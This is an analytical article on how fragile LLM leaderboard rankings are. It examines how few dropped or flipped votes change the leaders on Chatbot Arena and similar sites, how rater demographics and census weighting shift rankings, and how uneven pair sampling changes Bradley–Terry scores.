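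In the first of the two decisive votes, a user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install with pip. The user preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, a small open model, although it breaks off mid-sentence. In the second, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the list from StripedHyena-Nous-7b, which suggested chatbots and image recognition and had little to do with C++. StripedHyena-Nous-7b ranked 45th. Vicuna-13b ranked 43rd according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, though Huang and colleagues place it 22nd in an appendix.

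Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers and rate their difference from 1 (very similar) to 5 (one clearly better). It favored GPT-4's answer in both pairs, rating the difference 4.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, as suggesting that a user may have misclicked or not paid attention.

That may have happened, but the finding is weak evidence for it. Upset losses have the most influence, so the search would find them even if every rater had been careful. A model that wins 80% of its contests with a weak opponent still loses the other 20%. Deleting only these two votes would not be a fair way to clean the data, because a fair cleanup would also remove GPT-4-1106-preview's upset losses, and either model might then rank higher.

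### Below first place

Changing the top three on Chatbot Arena took dropping 29 votes, but changing the top five took dropping only three, and changing the top ten or the top twenty took dropping one. The vote that decided the top ten was a win for Gemini Pro over Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Without it, the two models swap tenth and eleventh place. The three votes that decided the top five were all wins for Qwen1.5-72B-Chat over GPT-4-1106-preview. Dropping them puts Qwen below Mistral Medium, which was in none of those matchups. In every case Huang and colleagues examined, though, the dropped votes involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

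Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that the top three was the hardest set to change, and that most sets further down needed only a few changes. How many changes a set needs depends on the gap between the two models on either side of the cutoff, and on a board of 64 models, many neighbors have almost equal scores.

The full ranking is much more stable than any one of these boundaries. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 votes to change the ranking of all 64 models as much as possible. Flipping them lowered Kendall's tau from 1 to about 0.985, meaning about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Dropping 30 votes lowered it to about 0.994, or about six pairs. When they picked the votes at random, tau barely changed. Webdev Arena was less stable, and well-chosen flips lowered its tau to about 0.65. Oyarhoseini and colleagues attribute this to its sparse comparisons, which leave some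 scores based on little evidence.

### Human raters and LLM judges

Replacing people with a language model made no consistent difference. On Chatbot Arena the leader fell after 2 drops with human votes and after 9 with an LLM judge. On MT-bench the human ranking was the sturdier one, at 92 drops to 40. (Huang and colleagues print 4% as the share for those 40 votes in one table, which would make the LLM-judged version the most robust of all, but 40 out of 2,400 is 1.7%.)

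Whether human votes or an LLM judge give the more fragile ranking on Chatbot Arena depends on how the analysis treats ties. With ties excluded, displacing the leader took 9 dropped votes in the human data and only 4 in the LLM judge's. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of rater gives systematically more fragile rankings. Their comparison supports that, but it is little evidence of whether people or language models judge more reliably, because a careful judge who finds two models nearly equal will produce a fragile ranking, and a judge with a strong, irrelevant bias can produce a very stable one.

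### Why the two searches disagree

The two papers report the same number of drops for three datasets: 9 for Chatbot Arena with an LLM judge, 6 for tennis and 92 for MT-bench with human raters. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed more drops for the other four, including 5 rather than 2 for Chatbot Arena and 179 rather than 18 for Webdev Arena.

The estimates of each vote's effect differ slightly because Oyarhoseini and colleagues correct for leverage, which can change the votes selected for removal. Each count is only an upper limit on the minimum number of votes needed, so the lower count is closer to the true minimum. Huang and colleagues confirmed by refitting that dropping 18 votes changes the leader on Webdev Arena, so the true minimum there is 18 or less. The search that returned 179 therefore overshot by at least 161 votes, even with the more refined estimate.

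The flip counts suggest the same problem. On MT-bench and Vision Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed exactly half as many flips as drops, which is about what one expects between models of similar strength. On Webdev Arena they needed only 12 flips, a fifteenth of their number of drops. The difference could be that large if the dropped votes were very predictable wins, but Huang and colleagues found that 18 drops were enough, which suggests that most of the difference came from a poor choice of votes to drop.

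Changing the leader by adding votes was harder. On Chatbot Arena, nine extra votes changed the leader, even when the researchers chose only which models were paired and the higher-scored model won every time. On MT-bench, Vision Arena and Webdev Arena, their search found no set of added votes, up to 5% of the dataset, that changed the leader.

### Are these only near-ties?

One objection is that two almost equal models can easily swap places, and that a leaderboard with confidence intervals already shows this. The objection is correct for first place on Chatbot Arena, and Huang and colleagues' random deletions can be used to estimate how close the two models were.

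Dropping a random 1% of the votes typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. On Chatbot Arena, 23 of 100 such deletions changed the leader. If the movements follow a normal distribution, a 23% chance of reversal means the lead was about 0.74 times the typical movement, or about 7% of its standard error. Deletions of 0.1%, which changed the leader in 3 of 100 trials, imply a lead of about 6% of its standard error. A lead normally has to reach 196% of its standard error to count as statistically clear, so a reader who checked the confidence intervals would not have declared either preview model the winner.

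Putting GPT-4-0125-preview clearly ahead would require dropping perhaps 30 to 60 votes, no more than about 0.1% of the data. This rough estimate assumes that dropping two votes was just enough to close a gap of 7% of a standard error, and that later drops would have as much effect as the first two.

Huang and colleagues respond to the objection by repeating their test with each model given the best rank its confidence interval allows. Several models can then share first place, and the result changes when any model joins or leaves that group. Changing the group took dropping 29 comparisons on Chatbot Arena with human raters, 75 with the LLM judge, 125 on Vision Arena, 25 on Search Arena and 160 on Webdev Arena. The counts for MT-bench stayed at 92 and 40.

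These results are a weaker answer to the objection than they seem. On Chatbot Arena, dropping 29 votes let another model into a first place that the two GPT-4 previews must already have shared, given how close they were. That is a milder change than a new leader. On Search Arena, the change under the interval-based rule took 25 dropped votes and the simple change of leader took 61, so the interval-based rule isn't always stricter.

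On Webdev Arena, one model held first place alone, with an interval that overlapped no other, yet dropping 18 votes was enough to put a different model on top. The gap between intervals therefore did not show that the lead was robust to dropping a few votes. The same 18 drops must also change the interval-based result, because no other interval can lie entirely above one that contains the highest score. The minimum under the interval rule is therefore at most 18, not 160. The cause may be that the challenger had few votes, so that removing a handful of its losses could raise its score a lot.

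Oyarhoseini and colleagues' stricter test counts a reversal only if the two models' intervals don't overlap after the refit. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as a simple swap. On Chatbot Arena, dropping 2 votes was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and dropping 19 was enough to separate their intervals in the new order. On Vision Arena, 4 drops were enough to swap the models in 14th and 15th place, and 43 to separate their intervals. On Webdev Arena, 3 were enough to swap the models in 12th and 13th place, and 342 to separate their intervals.

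The test for each dataset covered only the boundary where such a separation was closest to happening, so the results describe the weakest point in each ranking and do not directly show how robust first place is. They do show that intervals can make a ranking look more robust than it is. At 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, changing 0.03% of the votes reversed the order, and the reversed order had statistical support.

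The objection is also weaker for later versions of the leaderboard, where the leader was not always nearly tied with second place. The Chatbot Arena data date from around the start of 2024, and Arena has since changed how it weights pairs and repeated prompts, so these counts don't carry over directly. In the July 2025 sample table, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clear lead, while fourth and fifth place were almost level. In that table, changing which models make the top four would probably be much easier than changing the leader.

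### Do expert raters make MT-bench robust?

Huang and colleagues say that MT-bench is probably more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. They add that such questions may produce more decisive results, and MT-bench does have fewer ties (23% of its human votes, compared with 31% on Chatbot Arena). If this explanation is right, recruiting better raters could make leaderboards more robust. But unlike Chatbot Arena, MT-bench compares only six models, which are far apart in quality. First-place GPT-4 won 63% of its decisive votes against second-place Claude-v1. That share would correspond to a gap of about 90 points between models that differ only in score.

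Several results in the two papers help separate these explanations. When an LLM judge replaced the experts, changing the leader of MT-bench still took 1.7% of the votes, about 90 times the share for Chatbot Arena with an LLM judge. Expert raters therefore cannot account for that difference. Changing the leader of the tennis ranking, which has only ten players and no raters or prompts, took 2.2%.

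The number of models matters because adding models spreads the votes more thinly. Suppose M models of equal strong strength all meet equally often in a total of N votes. By the influence formula, dropping one vote between the top two changes their gap by about 2(M − 1)/N, and dropping a vote between one of them and a third model changes it by half as much. For a vote between the top two, the change is 10/N with 6 models and 126/N with 64. Closing the same gap therefore takes a much smaller share of the votes on the larger board, although the votes between any two models soon run out there. Allowing for that limit, a gap that takes 2.7% of the votes to close with 6 models would take about 0.4% with 64. This is only a rough guide because the models on MT-bench are not equally strong, but it shows that percentages from boards of different sizes are not directly comparable.

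The size of the gap between models explains much of the remaining difference. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that dropping 13 votes or flipping 7 was enough to swap second and third place on MT-bench. Those 13 votes are 0.39% of the total, a seventh of the share needed to unseat GPT-4, even though the experts and questions were the same. By the same rough conversion, the share would be about 0.04% on a board of 64 models, close to the 0.05% needed to change the top three on Chatbot Arena.

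Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in the other direction by widening the gap at the top of Chatbot Arena. After they removed every vote involving GPT-4-1106-preview, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of 2. After they removed all of the leader's rivals in the top five, it required dropping 63, about thirty times the original number, even though the raters and the kinds of prompts were the same.

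Expert raters may still help, because careless votes pull every win share towards one half and narrow the gaps between scores. More attentive raters should widen those gaps. To measure by how much, experts and ordinary visitors would have to judge the same answers from the same models, so that the number of models and their true differences in quality stay fixed.

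## Does the ranking change when the mix of raters changes?

Suppose that 60% of the raters in group 1 and 45% of the raters in group 2 prefer model X to model Y. If group 1 holds a share s of the total weight, X's share of the weighted vote is

0.60s + 0.45(1 − s),

which exceeds one half only when s is greater than one third. On a site where group 1 casts 40% of the votes, X leads with 51%. On a site where it casts 30%, Y leads with 50.5%, although both groups vote exactly as before.

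In general, if X wins a share a of group 1's votes and a share b of group 2's, the two models tie when group 1's share of the weight is

s* = (½ − b) / (a − b).

The break-even share is one group's share of the mix at which models X and Y tie. It lies between 0 and 1 only if the two groups prefer different models. If X wins 80% of the votes against Y in one group and 51% in the other, the groups disagree a lot about how much better X is, but no mix of them puts Y ahead.

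The break-even share is an estimate, and often a rough one. With 500 votes from each group in the example, its standard error is 11 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%. The error grows as a and b get closer, because the formula divides by their difference.

A ranking can also stay the same when a change in the mix of raters reverses the result between two models. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example with three models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each time with 80% of the vote. Spanish speakers vote the same way except that model 3 beats model 1 by the same margin, which creates a cycle. Model 1 beats both other models, making it the Condorcet winner, as long as English speakers hold more than half the weight. Below half, model 3 beats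 model 1 and there is no Condorcet winner. But if every pair of models gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the models 1, 2, 3 for any English share above zero. For example, at an English share of 40%, model 3 ranks last even though it wins 56% of the votes against model 1.

### Matching the raters to a population

In post-stratification, an analyst divides the raters into groups, estimates the result in each group, and averages these estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the target population. For a simple vote share, this is the same as weighting each vote by its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the sample.

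Suppose group 1 casts 700 of 1,000 votes but makes up 30% of the target population. The raw vote share for X is 55.5%. Post-stratification gives each of group 1's votes a weight of 0.43 and each of group 2's a weight of 2.33, and X's share falls to 49.5%. Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 votes estimate this share only about as precisely as 570 equally weighted votes would.

The method corrects only the balance between groups. If the older people who join online studies have different tastes from other older people, giving them more weight doesn't make them more typical. The method also requires knowing who the raters are, so it can't be applied to Arena's anonymous voters.

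### A leaderboard with census weights

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, a leaderboard that uses post-stratification to represent adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants, and they recruited their raters there. Prolific would benefit commercially if they found that careful rater selection matters. The researchers have released their data, so others can check the results.

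The study had 23,404 participants and 28 models. Petrova and colleagues recruited for 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each of the US and UK, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Participants chose their own topic and exchanged at least three turns with two anonymous models, which received identical messages. They then picked a winner or a tie on five questions, including which model was better overall. At five per conversation, the 119,890 judgements work out to 23,978 conversations, barely more than one per participant, so heavy users can't dominate the result.

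The statistical model gives each AI model i a baseline score θᵢ and adjusts it for the rater's age group, ethnic group and politics. The advantage of model i over model j for a particular rater is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + α(uᵢ − uⱼ),

where uᵢ is the sum of model i's three adjustments for that rater and α = 1/√3 keeps their combined effect on the scale of a single one. The probabilities of a win for i, a tie and a win for j are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^−η, where ν measures how readily raters declare ties. The fit is hierarchical, which means that it estimates all the groups together and shrinks the adjustments towards zero where the data give little evidence of a difference.

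Petrova and colleagues then compute a score for the whole population:

θᵢ(population) = θᵢ + α (Σ w_age u_age + Σ w_ethnicity u_ethnicity + Σ w_politics u_politics).

Each sum runs over the groups on one axis, w is a group's share of the population, and u is model i's adjustment for that group. The adjustments on each axis average to zero, so the baseline score describes a population in which all the groups on an axis are equally large. The census weights change the ranking only to the extent that the real groups are unequal. (Neither country's census asks about party affiliation, so the political weights must rest on some other source.)

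Rankings varied most with raters' age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among US raters aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

Some of these shifts would occur by chance, because each group's ranking is based on fewer votes than the overall ranking. But the 22 groups had similar numbers of comparisons (1,848 to 2,636 each), so chance should affect the three axes to a similar degree. By this rough estimate, chance can explain at most about 1.3 of the 2.8 places for age.

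The leader was much more secure, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clear gap over second place while many models further down had nearly equal scores. Its posterior probability of being first overall was 95.6%, meaning that it had the highest score in that share of the sets of scores drawn from the fitted model. This figure applies to the census weights that Petrova and colleagues chose, and a different model would have come first if the weights had matched a service used mainly by young Americans.

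The weighting formula also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Petrova and colleagues tested this on tie rates and found that combinations of groups explained between 7% and 50% of the variation. Some UK combinations had very few observations, such as the 26 from Black supporters of Reform UK. The researchers kept the additive model because including every combination would risk fitting noise. But tie rates measure how decisive raters are and give little information about which models they prefer. The test therefore doesn't settle whether, for example, the preferences of older Democrats and older Republicans differ by more than the separate effects of age and politics predict.

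### An earlier study across 75 countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected data in late 2023, when the models were much weaker. They recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, also through Prolific, including UK and US samples matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

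In a case study, Kirk and colleagues examined how the choice of participants affects the ranking. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, balanced so that everyone held the same number of conversations about values, controversial subjects and topics of their own choice. They converted the ratings into pairwise wins and ranked the models by a method related to Google's PageRank, in which a model gains more from beating strong models. Restricting the data to US participants moved Google's PaLM 2 down four places. Llama-7B dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven among those in Africa.

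These regional shifts are hard to interpret because Kirk and colleagues also found that small samples are very noisy. When they repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models shared the high scores fairly evenly. A shift of seven places in one region is therefore evidence of a regional preference only if shifts that large are rare in random groups of the same size. Topics also complicate the comparison, because people in different places asked about different things and some models handled controversial topics better than others.

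In a second case study, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of participants pick the model with the highest average rating, then measured how well it suited other people. Small groups were more likely to pick a poor model. The US sample as a whole tended to be worse off when 100 US men chose than when 100 people from the full sample did. When 100 white participants chose, the average for the population was, if anything, slightly better than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off. A ranking can therefore suit people well on average but suit a minority badly. Weighting raters by population share doesn't prevent this, because a small group still has a small weight.

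Kirk and colleagues also point out that even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being the favorite among the four answers shown. A model with that chance can still win large majorities in pairwise votes. If the other three models were equally good and choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four options, a model chosen 45% of the time would beat each of the others in 71% of pairwise votes.

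### Do speakers of different languages disagree?

Arena's public data record the language of each prompt. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analyzed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages. They conclude that the global ranking hides groups whose preferences are internally consistent but conflict with one another, and that language largely defines these groups. They propose replacing the single ranking with a small portfolio of rankings, but several of their arguments are weaker than they look.

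The paper's first argument is that most decisive votes cancel out, because each is matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. (The share is given as nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72.28% in the text.) But many votes cancel whenever a contest is close. If one model wins a share p of a pair's votes, with p above one half, then 2(1 − p) of the votes cancel. A figure of 72.28% means that the more popular model in each pair won about 64% of the votes on average, which would happen even if every rater had the same 64% chance of preferring it. In the contest that A won by 510 votes to 490, 98% of the votes cancel even if there are no groups of raters with different preferences.

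Moondra and colleagues also describe Arena's top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable. They convert the 50-point spread in these models' scores on 4 May 2026 to a win probability of 0.53 for first place against fiftieth, but the correct figure on Arena's scale is about 0.57. Their conversion table uses powers of e instead of 10, although they define 400 points as odds of about 10 to 1. Two models with a win probability this close to 0.5 can still be statistically distinguished with enough votes. About 200 direct votes are enough to tell 0.57 from an even split, and about 1,000 are enough for 0.53.

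Their main evidence that language matters is that rankings fitted to one language or language family spread the models about a hundred times further apart than the global ranking does. That increase is too large to plausibly reflect preferences. Even a spread of 50 points would become 5,000, which means odds of about 3 trillion to 1 on the usual Elo scale and about 270,000 to 1 on their version, which uses powers of e.

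Small samples can produce such numbers. Moondra and colleagues fit a separate ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, but ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 scores. With 50 votes, each model appears about twice on average. Many models therefore have only wins or only losses, which pushes their fitted scores towards plus or minus infinity. They also compare the language groups with random groups, which had smaller spreads, but this rules out small samples as the explanation only if the random groups were equally small.

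They give an example of the problem. Among Italian creative-writing prompts, one vote pattern put a version of Llama 4 Maverick above GPT-4.1 mini, and another put o3 above an experimental Amazon model. The fit ranked all four models even though nobody had compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The same caution applies to their finding that Grok 4, third in the global ranking, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Grok 4 was one of the newest models in the data, so it probably had few votes in those languages.

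They also judge each ranking on the votes used to fit it. A ranking with 51 adjustable scores can match 50 votes almost perfectly and still predict the next vote no better than a coin toss. A fairer test would be, for example, to fit a ranking to half of the German votes and check whether it predicts the other half better than the global ranking does.

The data don't identify the voters, so a few frequent users could have cast many of the votes in a small language group. Results could also differ between languages even if voters had the same tastes, because a model that writes clumsy Thai would lose votes on Thai prompts whoever judged them.

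Language can still matter for a ranking. Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena's votes into four language groups. In the pooled data, their method selected Gemini 2.5 Pro alone as the strongest model. When they instead looked for the model or mix of models with the best result in its worst language group, the method selected a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. It would have selected Gemini alone if Gemini had beaten every rival in all four groups. So at least one rival matched or beat Gemini in at least one group, and giving that group enough weight could change which of the two models wins.

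### When groups agree

In a study of political debates, raters of different ages, sexes and political views produced similar rankings. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 debaters, of which 13 were computer science students and nine were systems built from three language models. A total of 3,234 UK raters read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. Each rater made three judgements, which gave 42 judgements for every pair of debaters. Robinson and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each demographic group.

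| Group of raters | Judgements | Pairs of debaters in a different order from the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,580 | 2.6% |
| Left-leaning | 4,773 | 3.0% |
| Men | 4,095 | 4.8% |
| Centrist | 3,582 | 3.5% |
| Age 31–40 | 2,943 | 5.6% |
| Age 18–30 | 2,322 | 4.3% |
| Age 41–50 | 2,037 | 7.8% |
| Age 51–60 | 1,425 | 8.2% |
| Right-leaning | 1,341 | 10.8% |
| Age 61–70 | 795 | 10.4% |
| Age 70 and over | 174 | 22.1% |

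The differences grow almost steadily as the groups get smaller, as we would expect from chance. Large groups also match the overall ranking partly because they contribute so many of its judgements. The oldest group made 174 judgements, fewer than one for each of the 231 pairs, so its ranking is very weak evidence of older people's preferences. Right-leaning raters differed from the overall ranking on 10.8% of pairs, but the 51–60 age group, which was only slightly larger, differed on 8.2%. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe these patterns as hypotheses for later work.

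The contrast with HUMAINE shrinks when both studies use the same measure. Robinson and colleagues also report Spearman's footrule, the total number of places that competitors move. Dividing it by the number of competitors gives the average shift, the measure Petrova and colleagues use. The average shift is 1.7 places for age and 1.1 for politics on a list of 22, or 8% and 5% of the list. The corresponding figures for HUMAINE are 10% and 5%. The shifts for politics are almost the same size, although one study presents its shifts as close agreement and the other as substantial disagreement.

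The persuasion study also compared very unequal competitors. All nine AI systems finished above all 13 students, and moderate differences in raters' tastes can't reverse a large gap. The raters were also similar to each other. They all lived in the UK, spoke English as a first or primary language and had some higher education.

Individual raters often disagreed about which speaker was more persuasive. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The group rankings were still similar, because disagreements unrelated to age, sex or politics largely average out within each group.

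Rankings for single raters are harder still to interpret. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares the rankings of 115 active Chatbot Arena users with the global one and finds a correlation below 0.1 for 66 of them, which it presents as strong evidence that most users' preferences diverge from the aggregate. But even an active user judges only a small part of the possible pairs, so a personal ranking is noisy and could correlate weakly with the global one even if everybody had the same tastes. One could check this by splitting each user's votes in half and computing a ranking from each half. If the two rankings agree with each other better than with the global one, the user does have different preferences.

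### Dropping or reweighting whole raters

The audits of real leaderboards described earlier drop individual votes. Dropping whole raters would be a natural next step, since unusual tastes or inattention can affect all of a person's votes. The same search would work if it added together the influences of each rater's votes. Nobody seems to have published such an audit of a public leaderboard. The two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena came from at most two people, but removing those people would also remove their other votes, which might favor either model.

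Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) come closer in a paper on training models, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They select and reweight whole raters from PRISM to resemble US adults, using a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery subject to quotas. Their quotas cover age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas to within 10% had 145 members.

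The lottery gives each rater i a probability πᵢ of being on the panel. Sana and colleagues use it in two ways:

- The "hard panel" draws one panel and trains only on its members' preferences, giving each member the same total weight.
- The "soft panel" keeps everyone but gives each comparison the weight πᵢ/Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of comparisons that rater i supplied.

The soft objective is the hard objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. A leaderboard could use the same weights in its Bradley–Terry fit.

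Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on each version of the data and judged them against 75 principles that a representative US panel had chosen in an earlier project. The hard panel came first under all six ways of combining the judgements, and the soft panel beat training on unweighted data. This suggests that reweighting raters can change a model's behavior in the intended direction. The hard panel's advantage over the soft one is less informative, because the two objectives agree on average and the main experiments drew only one panel. Another draw might have done worse. The panel matched the US population on seven attributes, but it included people from outside the country.

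### Whose preferences should the weights represent?

A preference share has no meaning until someone specifies a population. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, write this into the definition. For a prompt x with answers A and B, the true preference is

p*(x) = the probability that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers B to A.

Changing the population changes p*(x), even if no individual changes their mind. Li and colleagues use the definition to train LLM judges that predict how opinions are split. Their labels come from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiments don't measure the preferences of any human population.

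The simplest target population is a site's existing users. This suits a company choosing a model for similar customers, but the people who vote are not a random sample of users. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a leaderboard run by the French government, which has published Bradley–Terry rankings since November 2025. It warns that the user population and self-selection affect the results, and recommends treating positions as indicative. The target also depends on whether each user or each conversation counts equally. If young people hold most of the conversations, a ranking weighted by conversation will reflect their tastes more than one weighted by user.

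The general public is a better target for a public service, or for a model whose answers affect people who never chose to use it. But under census weights, someone who never needs help with code counts as much as someone who needs it every day. Such rankings also cover only people researchers can recruit. HUMAINE, PRISM and the persuasion study all used Prolific, so even if their raters matched the census perfectly, they would still all be people who take paid online studies.

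Giving experts extra weight makes sense when most raters can't tell whether an answer is right. In the persuasion study, Robinson and colleagues ranked debaters both by how persuasive raters found them and by who won under formal rules, in which a speaker loses by conceding or withdrawing their opening claim. The two rankings put 38% of pairs in opposite orders. A student came first under the formal rules, while the two systems that raters found most persuasive came 13th and 14th. Rankings from individual demographic groups differed from the formal ranking on 30% to 43% of pairs, so reweighting those groups would be unlikely to recover it. But the language models controlled when they conceded, so one that rarely did could rank higher under the formal rules than its arguments justified. Experts have less claim to extra weight on questions of tone or style, where the ranking is meant to measure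 the preferences of the people who will read the answers.

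## Does the ranking depend on which models, responses and prompts are compared most often?

Changing how often a site compares each pair of models can reorder them, even if the raters and their tastes stay the same. When the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe the votes exactly, the order depends partly on how often each pair is compared, and collecting more votes doesn't remove that effect. If the formula is exact, the scores approach the same values as votes accumulate, regardless of how often each pair is compared.

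Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive both results from one identity. Let qᵢⱼ be the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, fᵢⱼ the true share of votes that i wins against j, and pᵢⱼ the fitted probability. With unlimited votes, the maximum-likelihood scores are the ones that minimize

−Σ qᵢⱼ [ fᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − fᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ) ], summed over all pairs.

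For each pair, the bracket with its minus sign is a cross-entropy, which splits into two parts. One is the entropy of fᵢⱼ, which doesn't depend on the scores. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(f ‖ p) = f log(f/p) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when p equals f and positive otherwise. The quantity to minimize is therefore

a constant + Σ qᵢⱼ D(fᵢⱼ ‖ pᵢⱼ).

So the fit minimizes the average divergence between true and fitted preferences, weighting each pair by how often the site compares it.

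### If the formula is true

If some set of scores reproduces every fᵢⱼ, those scores make every divergence zero. Their sum can't go below zero, so these scores are the best fit for any pair distribution whose comparisons link all the models, directly or through other models.

How the comparisons are spread across pairs of models still affects precision. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses an analogy with an electrical circuit, in which each comparison is a one-ohm wire between two models. The error in the estimated gap between two models then depends mainly on the electrical resistance between them, which is low when many wires connect them. For models of similar strength, the standard error is about 347 × √R Elo-scaled points, where R is the resistance. A thousand direct votes between A and B give a standard error of 11 points. If A and B have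 never been compared, but each has a thousand votes against C, the standard error is 15.5 points. With a thousand votes for each of the three pairs, it is 9 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, says that the Bradley–Terry model assumes an "unbiased sampling process". The votes within each pair do have to be representative of how raters would judge those two models. But the assumption is too strict for how often each pair is compared, because these frequencies don't bias the scores, no matter how uneven they are, if the Bradley–Terry formula is true.

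### A cycle with three different winners

Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the vote. No scores can reproduce these results. If each pair is compared equally often, all three models tie, because each wins 60% against one opponent and 40% against the other.

Now double the number of A–B comparisons. C still meets A and B equally often, so its balance condition is

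(0.6 − p_CA) + (0.4 − p_CB) = 0.

The two fitted probabilities add up to 1, which puts C's score exactly halfway between the other two. Set C's score to 0, A's to d and B's to −d. The condition for A is

2(0.6 − p_AB) + (0.4 − p_AC) = 0.

For small gaps, the win probability is approximately one half plus a quarter of the gap, so this becomes 2(0.1 − d/2) − 0.1 − d/4 = 0. The solution is d = 0.08, or about 14 Elo-scaled points. A is first, C is 14 points behind and B is 28 points behind. By symmetry, doubling one of the other pairs puts a different model first:

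| Pair with twice as many votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C tie | | |
| A–B | A | C (14 points behind) | B (28 behind) |
| B–C | B | A (14 behind) | C (28 behind) |
| C–A | C | B (14 behind) | A (28 behind) |

Doubling the A–B votes improves the fit for that pair and worsens it for the other two. The fitted probability that A beats B rises from 50% to 54%, closer to the true 60%. The fitted probabilities that B beats C and that C beats A each fall from 50% to 48%, further from the true 60%. A now leads B by 28 points. After roughly a thousand votes in total, that lead would be statistically significant, although it results entirely from the site's choice of pairs. With only 10% more A–B votes, A would lead B by about 4 points.

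The formula can also fail without a cycle. Pukdee and colleagues give a general condition for when it holds, which implies that for any three models, the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must multiply to 1. In the 60% cycle, they multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4. They multiply to 9 in the earlier example, where A won 55% against both B and C but B won 90% against C, and the order there also depended on the sampling.

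Pukdee and colleagues used a simulation with 16 items to test what the fitted scores converge to. They altered a set of preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the best-fitting ones about as closely as they did with unaltered preferences. But the predicted win probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered preferences. This confirms that more data can't remove the misfit. The simulation kept fixed how often each pair was compared, so it doesn't measure how far the scores move when those frequencies change.

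### When the scores depart from the Borda order

The Bradley–Terry order matches the Borda order when all pairs are compared equally often, because the numbers of comparisons cancel out of the balance condition. With unequal sampling, each term is still multiplied by nᵢⱼ, the number of comparisons for that pair. The sums for two models can then weight the same opponent differently, so the two orders can differ. In the 60% cycle, all three models have a Borda count of 50% under any sampling scheme, but doubling the comparisons for one pair gives them different Bradley–Terry scores. As the number of comparisons grows, a leaderboard fitted to unevenly sampled pairs may therefore converge to an order other than the Borda order.

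### Why sites compare some pairs more often

Sites have good reasons to sample unevenly. A vote between two equally strong models gives about five times as much information about the gap between them as a vote when one model has a 95% chance of winning. New models also need votes quickly because they start with none.

Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval:

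probability ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the estimated variance for that pair. For two pairs with the same v, this makes one with 100 votes about 31 times as likely to come up next as one with 1,000.

Sites also sample unevenly to improve the user experience. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena gave this reason for showing the best models more often. As of December 2025, its *Leaderboard Policy* made models more likely to appear if their scores were higher or more uncertain. By April 2026, Arena described sampling as "typically uniform", with new and leading models appearing more often. Under either policy, the leading models are compared with each other more often than if every pair were equally likely.

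Inverse-probability weighting is meant to undo this by dividing each vote's weight by the chance that the site picked that pair. In the 60% cycle with twice as many A–B votes, each A–B vote gets half the weight of any other vote, and the three models tie again.

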